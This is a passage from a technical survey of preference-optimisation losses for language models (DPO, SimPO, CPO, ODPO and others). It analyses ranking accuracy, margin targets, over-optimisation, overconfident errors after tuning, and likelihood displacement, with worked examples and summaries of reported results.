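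Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this problem premature satisfaction. In their example, the reference margin is −3 nats, the policy's is −1, and DPO's weight has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. But they use β = 1. At β = 0.1, the weight would be 0.45, and the policy's margin would have to rise 20 nats above the reference margin for the weight to reach 0.12. Premature satisfaction is therefore a serious problem only for pairs where the reference model favors the wrong response by an amount that is large relative to 1/β.

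HyPO addresses this by replacing the reference margin with zero whenever it is negative, and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. In the worked example, this raises the weight from 0.18 to 0.62. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on instruction-following benchmarks.

### How often trained models rank pairs correctly

Pairs like this one are common. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for four publicly released preference-tuned models: Zephyr-7B-DPO, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, Gemma-7B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, accuracy was 40–42% with raw log-probabilities. With per-token log-probabilities, which avoid most of the bias against long responses, it was 53–54%, barely better than guessing. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested also stayed below 60% on other common datasets.

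They also calculated the ranking accuracy that a perfectly trained model would achieve if the data contained the true share of raters who preferred each response. This ideal accuracy depends on β. For typical values of β, the ideal raw accuracy was 93–99%, and the ideal per-token accuracy was 97–98% for three of the models and 73% for Gemma. The released models fell short of these figures by 19 to 59 percentage points. So the DPO objective would in principle allow much better rankings, but the training runs end long before the models reach them.

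More recent measurements are similar. Yuan, Yu and colleagues computed the raw margins of three models based on Llama-3-8B on the training pairs of UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. Even a model trained with SimPO had a negative margin on about 45% of pairs, an accuracy of about 55%. SimPO trains the per-token margin, so this doesn't show that it failed at its own objective. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the raw margins of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a related dataset had a standard deviation of 47 nats.

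This spread helps explain why DPO corrects so few pairs. Suppose the raw margins follow a bell curve centred on zero with that standard deviation, and training raises every margin by 5 nats. Only pairs between −5 and 0 would become correctly ranked, about 9% of the wrongly ranked pairs. A gain of 10 nats would correct 17%. Chen and colleagues observed fewer than 10%, but on a different model and dataset, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that DPO can raise the margins of wrongly ranked pairs as much as the others and leave most of them wrong, because their margins start too far below zero.

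Reward accuracy, the version based on ρ, can't be compared with these figures. At the first step every pair is a tie, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives ties half credit, so reward accuracy starts at 50% however well the reference model ranks the pairs.

### Does DPO start with nothing to learn?

Kyunghyun Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post written just after SimPO appeared, argues that DPO may hardly train the model at all. He was also a co-author of Chen and colleagues' study. He replaces the logistic loss with a hinge that has no added target:

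max(0, κ · (reference's raw margin) − β · (policy's raw margin))

In DPO, κ equals β. Cho prefers to set κ separately, because two reference models can rank all responses in the same order while one is much more confident than the other. We can then adjust κ to correct for the difference in confidence.

If κ equals β and the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, as it usually does, the two terms cancel and the loss is zero on every pair. Each pair then sits at the hinge's corner, where the slope is undefined, so the software has to choose a value. If it chooses zero, training never begins. If it chooses the slope to the left of the corner, the first step moves a pair past the corner, where the gradient is zero. Cho is right that this loss provides almost no training signal. The usual reference-adjusted hinge avoids the problem by adding a target of 1, so each pair starts with a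 loss of 1 and a full gradient.

He then says, incorrectly, that the original DPO loss would also be very close to zero, with very little learning as a result. At ρ = 0 the logistic loss is log 2, or 0.693, and its push is half of the maximum. A weaker version of the claim is true, because the whole gradient is multiplied by β. At β = 0.1 the multiplier starts at 0.05, compared with 1 for supervised fine-tuning. This difference would matter a lot under plain gradient descent, but Adam mostly cancels it.

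Cho also tabulates which pairs a model learns from when κ is large. With κ = 2β, for example, a pair with a reference margin of +10 has to reach +20, while a pair with a reference margin of −10 only has to stay above −20, which it already does. The hinge loss then trains only on pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. Cho describes this as almost the original DPO, but in the original κ equals β, and the logistic loss gives all pairs the same weight at the start of training. Even with κ = 2β and β = 0.1, the logistic weights for the two example pairs would be 0.73 and 0.27, so the wrongly ranked pair would still get more than a third of the other pair's weight.

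He suspects that DPO mainly widens margins that are already positive, which matches what Chen and colleagues measured. But the initial weights can't be the reason.

### DPO as a soft hinge

Yang and colleagues arrive at the same hinge from the other direction. They prove that, as β grows without limit, the DPO loss divided by β approaches

max(0, reference's raw margin − policy's raw margin)

On this reading, DPO is a softened hinge loss whose target is the reference model's margin. If the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, the target is negative, and the policy can exceed it while still preferring the rejected response, as with the raw margin of −5 in the worked case.

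This picture helps show where DPO's gradient fades, but it is exact only in the limit as β goes to infinity. At any finite β, the scaled loss exceeds the hinge by log(1 + exp(−β|ρ|)) / β. This gap is widest at ρ = 0, where training starts and where Cho's argument relies on the loss behaving like a hinge. At β = 0.1, the gap there is 6.9 nats.

Yang and colleagues also argue that policies can get stuck between the reference margin and zero because the gradient weakens on the way. At β = 0.1, the gradient weight on a pair that started at −20 does fall to 24% of its initial value by the time the raw margin reaches zero, and the weight on a pair that started at −47 falls to less than 2%. But every pair starts with the same weight of one half, so they can't be right that a very negative reference margin makes the gradient small to begin with.

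Their main theorem is that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if the best RLHF policy ranks every pair correctly, which means the reward must be large enough to correct any wrong ranking by the reference model. This condition seems too strong. Suppose nine in ten raters prefer the same response in a pair, the reference margin is −30, and β = 0.1. The best RLHF policy raises the margin by 22 nats, to −8. If the data reflect the raters' split, the best DPO policy also ends at −8, so the two methods agree even though both rank the pair wrongly. They differ in the theorem because it compares RLHF on the true reward with DPO on labels that all favor the same response, for which DPO's ideal margin is infinite. A reward model trained on those labels would also have an infinite reward gap. They are still right that a low DPO loss doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, but Chen and colleagues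 had already shown this.

They estimate that the condition fails for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but this number depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The average correction from the reward is only 0.20 nats at β = 0.1, which implies a reward gap of 0.02. If the reward scores were in units of log-odds, that gap would mean raters agree only 50.5% of the time, so the scores probably use a different scale. If nine in ten raters agreed on each pair, the correction would be 22 nats, and the condition would still fail for about 28% of pairs, assuming a bell curve with the same spread.

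The proposed remedy is constrained preference optimisation (CPO). It adds a reward for preferring the chosen response to the RLHF objective, which leads to a DPO loss with an extra target for each pair:

loss = −log σ(βρ − w · [1/ref(chosen) + 1/ref(rejected)])

Here w is a weight, set to 0.25 in the main experiments. As written, the formula makes the target about 10²⁴ for a reference log-probability of −58, as in the invented pair from the first section. The push would then stay at its maximum throughout training, and changing w would make no practical difference. But the reported length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 does change with w. It was about 26% for w of 0.10 and 0.15, and between 31% and 34% from 0.20 to 0.40. The experiments presumably used some rescaled probability, such as an average per token.

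On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO came out slightly ahead of the alternatives:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.5% | 19.2% (17.8–20.7) |
| SLiC-HF | 15.1% | 22.9% (21.5–24.5) |
| IPO | 20.4% | 26.9% (25.3–28.5) |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% (27.2–30.4) |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% (27.3–32.3) |
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% (30.7–35.0) |

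The lead over SimPO is within the margin of error on Arena-Hard and tiny on AlpacaEval. Differences of this size have often disappeared when researchers tuned every method equally.

A second experiment is more convincing. Yang and colleagues deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO and CPO on the rest. Length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% for DPO, and 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for CPO. CPO also moved most of the affected pairs to a positive raw margin, while many stayed just below zero under DPO. So an added target does seem to help when the reference model is bad. The test didn't include SimPO or a constant target, so we can't tell whether CPO's particular formula matters.

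They did test one simpler fix, replacing negative reference margins with zero, which is the same change HyPO makes. It reached only 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. Plain DPO wasn't in that comparison, so the result doesn't directly contradict the large gains that Yuan, Yu and colleagues report for HyPO, but it makes me less sure how well those gains carry over to other setups.

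### Does the hinge loss find the largest margin?

The hinge loss needs a penalty on the size of the weights to find the separating boundary with the largest margin. Support vector machines (SVMs) combine the two, and the claim by Tang and colleagues that the hinge loss finds this boundary when the chosen and rejected responses are separable comes from SVMs. If the claim were true of the hinge loss alone, small margins at the end of a hinge run would be surprising.

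A linear model with two weights shows how the final margins can depend on where training starts. Suppose the difference between the two responses' features is (1, 0) for one pair and (1, 1) for another. With weights (a, b), the margins are a and a + b. A hinge loss with target 1 is zero whenever both margins are at least 1, so training stops at any such weights. For example, the weights (1, 5) give margins of 1 and 6, while (1, 0) gives margins of 1 and 1. If we start from (0, 0) and take very small steps, we end at (1, 0.33).

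An SVM finds the smallest weights that meet the target, which here are (1, 0). "Largest margin" means largest relative to the size of the weights. The smallest margin divided by the length of the weight vector is 1 for (1, 0), 0.95 for (1, 0.33) and 0.20 for (1, 5). The SVM solution's actual margins are 1 and 1, which add up to less than those of either of the other two. Even a true largest-margin separator would therefore leave the hardest pairs exactly at the target. In language model training, the equivalent penalty would be on the distance from the starting weights, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero.

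The logistic loss finds the largest-margin direction even without a penalty. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves this for linear models trained by gradient descent on data that some set of weights can separate perfectly. After t steps, the weights are roughly the SVM solution times log t, plus a remainder that shrinks relative to that term. This happens because, once all margins are large, each pair's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its margin, so nearly all of the gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest margins. The proof needs a loss that keeps falling and never reaches zero, so it doesn't cover the hinge loss. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) extends the analysis to other loss shapes and finds that losses with exponential tails, such as the logistic loss, give the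 best rate of convergence.

Even at the best rate, the direction converges very slowly. Its error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. The loss falls like 1/t, so it appears to have converged long before the direction has.

Sasaki and Sato apply this theorem to DPO by treating the language model as linear around its starting weights. They also assume that the pairs are separable and that training follows plain gradient descent for an unlimited time. Real runs last a few epochs and usually use Adam, which Soudry and colleagues point out leads to a different bias. The theory explains well why hard pairs come to dominate the updates, but we can't use it to predict how large the margins will be when a real run stops.

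## Does a larger margin give better text?

If a run ends with small margins, we can change the loss so that it asks for larger ones. Most methods that do this subtract a target from the margin inside the logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(s − t)

Here s is the margin on the scale the loss uses (βρ for DPO and βm for SimPO), and t is the target. SimPO gives every pair the same target, while other methods give larger targets to pairs whose chosen response is much better than the rejected one.

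### A target is not a resting point

The size of this loss's gradient with respect to s is proportional to σ(t − s). As in SimPO, the gradient is still at half its maximum when a pair reaches its target, so the margin keeps growing.

Suppose a DPO run with β = 0.1 would end with a ρ of 10 nats. In the rough model used earlier, where a margin rises at a rate proportional to its push, adding a target of t = 1 (10 nats) takes the same run to 14.8 nats, which is past the target. A target of t = 3 (30 nats) takes it to 22.8 nats, which is short of the target. Even an infinite target would take it only to 27 nats, because the push can't exceed twice its starting value under DPO. To go further, we would have to train for longer or raise the learning rate.

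The evidence that a fixed target improves generated text is mixed. In *SimPO*'s test, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly as γ increased, but its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose at first and then fell. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) added a fixed target of 1 to DPO and trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with six random seeds. UltraRM, a reward model released with that dataset, scored the resulting model's responses higher than plain DPO's on 54.9% of prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 11.7% both with and without the target.

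### Targets that follow the quality gap

A fixed target demands as much from a pair of nearly equal responses as from a pair where one response is clearly bad. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, proposed a target that depends on how far apart the two responses are in quality:

t = α · log(d), where d = score of chosen − score of rejected

The scores can come from human raters or from an automatic classifier, and α is normally 1. This method is known as ODPO.

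With α = 1, the push at the start of training is d / (1 + d) of its maximum. In one experiment, the scores ran from 0 for a clearly negative film review to 2 for a clearly positive one. On this scale, a pair with d = 1.9 starts at 66% of the maximum push and a pair with d = 0.1 starts at 9%, whereas DPO starts both at 50%. Because of the logarithm, the target is negative whenever d is below 1. So here ODPO mostly reduces the push on near-ties, and only slightly raises the target margin for the clearest pairs.

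Amini and colleagues also interpret the target t as the amount by which the chosen response must win. If we add a certain kind of random noise to each response's score, σ(s) is the probability that the chosen response comes out ahead, and σ(s − t) is the probability that it comes out ahead by more than t. This explains why SimPO's formula gave two equally good responses each a 27% chance of "beating" the other. The 27% is each response's chance of winning by more than 1, and the remaining 46% is the chance that neither does.

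"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" tests ODPO on three tasks. The first task was to train GPT2-Large to write positive film reviews, using 14 values of β and two samples from each trained model. With 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs, all the models with the best trade-off between positive sentiment and distance from the starting model were ODPO models. With 7,500 pairs, two-thirds were. In the second task, ODPO cut the toxicity of a 2.7-billion-parameter model almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely changed it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO reduced toxicity nearly as much as ODPO.

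The third task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and the results were weaker. GPT-4 compared ODPO's summaries directly with DPO's on 100 posts at each of five sampling temperatures. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. With 100 posts, the standard error is about five points, so only the 62% is more than two standard errors from 50%, and one such result in five comparisons could be luck.

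### Soft labels give the margin somewhere to stop

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, use the same information but leave the margin alone. Instead, they replace the label, which treats the chosen response as better with certainty, with a probability:

q = σ(k · quality gap)

loss = −q · log σ(βρ) − (1 − q) · log σ(−βρ)

k is a constant that converts rating points into log-odds. The push is now proportional to q − σ(βρ), which is zero when βρ equals k times the quality gap. With k = 0.5, for example, a gap of three rating points gives q = 0.82, and the loss is lowest at βρ = 1.5, or 15 nats at β = 0.1. If the margin goes beyond that, the loss pushes it back down.

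The next table compares this with plain DPO and with a target of 1.5. It gives the push as a share of the largest possible push under DPO.

| βρ | DPO | Target t = 1.5 | Soft label, q = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.18 |

Both methods use the quality gap, but they have opposite effects on the margin. A positive target makes the loss push the margin up harder than DPO does at every margin value, while the soft label weakens that push.

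Kim and colleagues trained Gemma models on two datasets and had GPT-4 score the models' answers on MT-Bench. When trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses GPT-4 had also rated, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 6.10 with their method and 6.09 with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.53 and 7.40. These gains are small. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, two DPO models trained with nominally the same recipe differed by almost 0.08.

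The second dataset contains Reddit replies, with user votes as the measure of quality. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.23 with soft labels and 6.49 with DPO, down from 6.84 before preference training. The smaller model improved from 5.13 to 5.57. Votes are a noisy measure of quality, so a wide margin probably isn't justified for many of these pairs. The largest gain in this experiment came from a loss that trains toward smaller margins than DPO does.

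### Targets without ratings

Many datasets have no ratings, and people are not very consistent when they give them. Chittepu and colleagues instead ask annotators to compare two preference pairs and pick the one with the clearer difference. The weaker pair's current margin then becomes the target for the stronger pair:

loss = −log σ(βρ of stronger pair − clip(βρ of weaker pair))

The clip function keeps the target between 0 and 10, because an unlimited target made training unstable. The target comes from a slowly updated average of the policy, and the loss doesn't send any gradient through it. If it did, the model could lower the loss by ranking the weaker pair wrongly.

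In the main experiments, they derived these comparisons from UltraFeedback's ratings. One version included every preference pair equally often as the stronger pair. The other drew pairs at random, so pairs with a large quality gap appeared more often. The results for Llama-3.2-3B were:

| Target | Ranking accuracy (by ρ) | Win rate against DPO (UltraRM) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
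| None (DPO) | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed at 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Rating gap | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Inferred, pairs equally often | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Inferred, random pairs | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The last method produced the best text by both measures, although its ranking accuracy was no better than DPO's. The method with by far the best ranking accuracy came third on UltraRM's win rate. That method did better on pairs with a small quality gap and worse on pairs with a large one, and Chittepu and colleagues suspect it fitted noise in the close pairs.

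The inferred targets may not explain the whole gain. These two runs used 120,000 comparisons, twice the number of preference pairs, so each pass through the data involved twice as many examples. Random sampling also repeats the clearest pairs more often. To partially check the effect of this repetition, Chittepu and colleagues multiplied each pair's DPO loss by its rating gap, with no target. This method won only 53.7% of comparisons with plain DPO, so extra weight on clear pairs doesn't seem enough to explain the gain.

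A smaller test used 5,000 preference pairs and had GPT-4.1-mini compare them. The inferred targets beat DPO 65% of the time, while targets based on UltraFeedback's ratings beat it 58% of the time. This test is more realistic because its comparisons don't come from ratings, which most datasets lack.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, need no extra labels at all. For each pair, they choose the target that makes the pair's current loss small, with a penalty for making the targets too unequal:

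minimise over tᵢ: −log σ(sᵢ − tᵢ) + τ · KL(shares ‖ equal shares)

A pair's share is its target divided by the sum of all the targets, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, every target would fall without limit. Lowering the target reduces the loss most for pairs with small margins, so these pairs get the lowest targets. The policy then trains on the shifted logistic loss with those targets.

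This method treats a small margin as a sign that the label is unreliable. But the margin comes from the model being trained, so a correct label that the model hasn't learned yet looks the same as a wrong one. Chen and colleagues found that DPO mostly improves pairs already in the right order, and this method might strengthen that tendency.

Sun and colleagues trained on responses that each model had written itself, with a separate reward model picking the best and worst of five. GPT-4 judged the results. Applying their method to SimPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 54.3% to 55.4%, and its Arena-Hard score from 31.5% to 37.3%. Mistral-7B-Instruct gained about two points on each benchmark, and they report gains of about six points on both for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Applying the method to DPO raised the Llama and Mistral scores by 0.4 to 2.4 points.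 The standard error on AlpacaEval is about 1.5 points, so many of these differences could be noise.

They also swapped some of the labels at random, to see whether the method copes better with wrong labels. Averaged over three win rates, its lead over SimPO on Mistral was 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 with 10% of them swapped and 1.6 with 20% swapped. If the method worked mainly by ignoring wrong labels, its lead should have grown as they became more common, so it seems to help for some other reason.

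These results favour adjusting the required margin for each pair over requiring a larger margin for all pairs. The fixed target of 1 did little for DPO, whereas methods that adjusted the margin for each pair often improved the text, even when they required a smaller margin for many pairs.

### The theoretical case for large targets

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) go further, arguing that a low loss can guarantee a correct ranking only if the loss includes a target margin, and that for large language models this target should be as large as stable optimisation allows.

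Their argument starts by showing that getting close to the lowest achievable loss doesn't guarantee correct ranking. Suppose the model can barely separate the responses in some pairs, whatever its weights. If it gives both responses in such a pair the same score, its loss is almost as low as it can be, but it hasn't ranked them correctly.

The proof is valid, but the paper's abstract claims more, namely that the ranking error can stay high even if the loss goes to zero. That can't happen with the logistic loss. In the example, the loss stays near log 2, or 0.693, because the model can't improve it. Every wrongly ranked pair has a loss of at least log 2, so

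share of pairs ranked wrongly ≤ average loss / 0.693

A DPO run with an average loss of 0.1 can rank at most 14% of its pairs wrongly. This limit applies to ranking by ρ, so the policy may still rank many more pairs wrongly by raw log-probability.

The negative result assumes that there are pairs that no choice of weights can separate by more than a tiny amount, which is also doubtful for language models. Later in the paper, Mohri and Zhong assume that the model can multiply all its scores by any positive number and rank every pair correctly. Such a model can separate any pair by any amount, so the two assumptions can't both hold. The second seems closer to the truth for a large model, at least on its training pairs.

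With a target, the guarantee becomes

share of pairs ranked wrongly ≤ average shifted loss / log(1 + exp(t))

A larger target increases the denominator, which by itself would tighten the bound, but it also increases the loss. If s = 5 for every pair, the bound on the share of wrongly ranked pairs is 1.0% with no target, 1.4% with t = 1 and 4.2% with t = 3. For a model that already ranks its pairs well, a larger target therefore loosens the bound. It can help only by making training produce wider margins.

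The advice to use very large targets comes from minimising a related bound. The target that minimises it is close to the widest margin the model can produce, which is very wide for a language model. This calculation treats the gap between the model's loss and the lowest achievable loss as a constant. For a model with given margins, that gap grows with the target, so the calculation doesn't show that larger targets are better.

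A further problem is that the bounds concern only the ranking of given responses. Mohri and Zhong ran one test of generated text, using a method with the target

t = τ · (distance in meaning between the two responses)

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with targets that vary between pairs, on a public set of about 7,000 preference pairs. PairRM, a model that compares two responses, rated its responses above those of a DPO-trained model in 58.5% of cases. This mildly supports varying the target between pairs, but it doesn't test whether larger targets are better.

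Another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with their explanation. They trained on 100 pairs of near-synonymous responses, on which their method is supposed to relax the demand for a margin. On the scale of s, DPO ended with a margin of about 1.7 and their method with one of about 6.3, so their method produced much wider margins on pairs it was meant not to force apart. Plain DPO has no target to relax, and the reported loss implies that their method's target was below 1, so the two losses should have behaved much alike. Some other difference between the runs probably caused the gap.

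### Quality can fall as margins grow

Text quality often peaks partway through training. Tang and colleagues saw this with every loss they tried. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. In some runs the decline began before the model had seen every training pair once.

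This is over-optimisation, also seen in reinforcement learning with a reward model. Early in training, the model learns broad differences between chosen and rejected responses, and these usually carry over to the text it generates. With more training, it increasingly fits details specific to the training pairs, while its own text drifts towards responses that the data barely cover.

These curves are plotted against distance from the reference model, not the margin. But both usually grow during a training run, and a larger target strengthens the push to increase them. When Amini and colleagues raised α, the multiplier on the target, the model wrote more positive film reviews but also moved further from its starting point. Raising the target can therefore improve the text in a run that would stop before the peak, but make it worse in one that would stop after it. This may be why results with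 a single fixed target vary so much.

How the target is calculated from the scores also matters. In the film-review task, ODPO reached a reward of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4 from the starting model. When Amini and colleagues used the score difference itself instead of its logarithm, the model reached the same reward at a divergence of about 1.

### Confident wrong answers

Wide margins may do harm in ways other than lowering average quality. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of models more than 20,000 factual questions from two public datasets. Each pair was a base model, trained only to predict text, and its instruction-tuned version. The researchers counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%.

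| Model | Confident wrong answers, base | Confident wrong answers, tuned | Confident answers that were right, base | Confident answers that were right, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% |

The last two columns were calculated from the published counts. The base models' confident answers were almost always right, but about a quarter of the confident answers from three of the tuned models were wrong, so a high probability from those three was a much weaker sign that the answer was correct.

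Part of the increase comes from the chat format in which tuned models normally receive questions. When Huang and colleagues removed it for three of the model families, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. The exact numbers are uncertain because the counts for the same model differ between experiments. For example, Qwen3-8B made 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison and 924 in the chat format comparison.

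The tuned models had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference losses. In a series of Llama checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning narrowed the next-token distribution, and preference training then widened the lead of the top answer. Inside Mistral-7B, the wrong answer's lead stayed near zero through most of the layers and grew past 4 points in the last ones. That lead is the difference between competing tokens' scores, so it isn't on the same scale as the margin between two responses in a preference pair.

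The better evidence on margins comes from Huang and colleagues, who modified DPO to cap margin growth. They argue that standard preference losses keep widening margins even when the model has no knowledge to support an answer. The cap depends on entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are, and is designed to take effect only when training continues on responses that the model's knowledge doesn't support.

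In runs of several epochs with Mistral-7B, this bounded loss produced up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than DPO, a reduction of 850, while maintaining scores on general reasoning benchmarks. These figures imply about 2,400 confident errors with DPO and 1,560 with the bounded loss, which is still 16 times as many as the base model made. Unlimited margin growth therefore seems to cause some of these errors, at least in long runs, but most of them remain when the margin is limited.

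A person who sees only the answers might not notice a difference between the two models, since an answer can be as well written at 60% confidence as at 99%. The difference matters when software uses the model's probabilities to decide which answers need checking. Huang and colleagues found that defences applied after training, such as asking the model to correct itself, could remove at most about 8% of the confident errors without also losing many correct answers.

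### How much a margin can tell us

Even for a single loss, the margin can't determine what the model will write. Suppose that a prompt has three kinds of response. The reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 1%, the rejected response 1% and everything else 98%. Two policies can both reach a ρ of 10 nats:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Everything else | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
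| Policy A | 1% | 0.00005% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Policy B | 98% | 0.004% | 2% | 4.4 |

Policy A writes almost the same text as the reference model, while policy B nearly always gives the chosen response, yet DPO assigns them the same loss. B is much better if the chosen response is excellent, but A may be better if that response was only preferred to a poor alternative.

Margins are more informative within one training recipe. If the data, loss, β and starting model stay the same, the average margin mostly reflects how far training has progressed. If we have also judged samples from several checkpoints, it can help us find the range of margins where the text is best. That range may change with the dataset or the learning rate, and there is no reason to expect quality to keep improving beyond it.

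Margins from different losses can't be compared directly, because they are on different scales. For the invented pair from the first section, the margin would be 0.4 under DPO with β = 0.1, 0.8 under SimPO with β = 2, and −18 nats under SLiC-HF, which means SLiC-HF would count the pair as wrongly ranked.

Dividing by β doesn't make the logged margins comparable. For two responses of 182 tokens each, a logged margin of 1 means a difference of 10 nats in DPO with β = 0.1 and 91 nats in SimPO with β = 2. DPO's 10 nats measure a change since the start of training, while SimPO's 91 include any preference the starting model had. Computing all three margins for each model on the same pairs would at least put the models on common scales. But two models with the same margin on a common scale can still write very different text, as policies A and B show.

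## Why does the preferred response itself become less likely?

The margin can grow even as the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose a policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −110 before training, and −160 and −175 after. The raw margin has grown from 10 to 15 nats. If β is 0.1 and the starting policy is the reference model, the DPO loss on this pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474. But the chosen response is now e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, times less likely than before training.

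*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the preference loss. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1, so whatever probability the chosen and rejected responses lose must go to other responses, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones.

A policy almost never generates a response with a log-probability of −100, so no user would notice that response becoming even less likely. The drop matters because the same updates also affect similar responses, which together may have had most of the probability. If the log-probability of a 182-token chosen response falls by 60 nats, its tokens become about 28% less probable on average. The policy may then become less likely to use the same words in other responses.

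### One update, two log-probabilities

As before, g_c and g_r are the gradients of the chosen and the rejected response's log-probability. One step of gradient descent on a pairwise loss moves the parameters by C · (g_c − g_r), where C is the learning rate times the push. A small step changes any log-probability by roughly the inner product of its gradient with that step. For the two responses, this gives

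change in log π(chosen) ≈ C · (‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r)

change in log π(rejected) ≈ C · (g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖²)

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this gradient entanglement, because each response's change depends on the other's gradient. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the earlier formula for the change in the margin, C · ‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative. The two log-probabilities have no such guarantee. There are three possible outcomes, shown here with invented gradients and C = 1:

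| g_c | g_r | g_c · g_r | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, −2) | 0 | +5 | −5 | +10 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 9 | −4 | −8 | +4 |
| (4, 1) | (2, 1) | 9 | +8 | +4 | +4 |

In the second row, ‖g_c‖² is 5 and ‖g_r‖² is 17. The inner product, 9, lies between them, so both responses become less likely. In the third row both become more likely, which is a problem if the aim was to suppress an unsafe rejected response. The chosen response can't become less likely while the rejected one becomes more likely, because the margin would then shrink.

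The chosen response becomes less likely when the cosine of the angle between the two gradients exceeds the ratio of the chosen gradient's length to the rejected gradient's, ‖g_c‖ / ‖g_r‖. If the rejected gradient is twice as long, a cosine above 0.5 is enough. If the two are equally long, the chosen response can't become less likely, to this approximation. The rejected gradient is often longer, probably because training makes the rejected response less and less likely, and unlikely tokens usually have larger gradients than likely ones.

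When the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses are nearly parallel, a small gain in margin can come with a large drop in the chosen response's log-probability. Suppose the two gradients point in the same direction and have lengths 12 (chosen) and 13 (rejected). The chosen response's log-probability changes by 144 − 156 = −12 and the rejected one's by 156 − 169 = −13, so the chosen response loses 12 nats for each nat of margin gained. At that rate, it loses 60 nats when the margin grows by 5, as in the opening example. A larger target margin would make the drop worse on such a pair.

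The chosen response's probability falls under the same condition, given earlier, that makes an SFT step lower the margin. On pairs that meet this condition, raising the chosen response's probability therefore conflicts with widening the margin.

The same three outcomes are possible under a hinge loss, since it moves the parameters in the same direction as DPO until the pair reaches its target margin. The target therefore limits how long training on a pair can lower the probability of that pair's chosen response, but the probability can still fall before the pair reaches the target.

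The threshold for raising the chosen response's probability changes when a loss weights the two responses differently. Under SimPO, the probability of the chosen response in the invented pair, with 40 chosen and 20 rejected tokens, rises only if g_c · g_r is below half of ‖g_c‖². In SLiC-HF, an SFT term on the chosen response adds to the weight of g_c and makes a rise more likely.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues compared these losses by training Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries. DPO tended to lower the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. SimPO and a length-normalised version of IPO lowered the per-token log-probabilities of both. The chosen response became more likely with SLiC-HF and other methods that add a term to keep its probability up.

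### Why shared wording makes it worse

Suppose the chosen response is "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment based on my judgement". The loss raises the probability of the last five words after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative". The two contexts are so similar that each change partly carries over to the other context.

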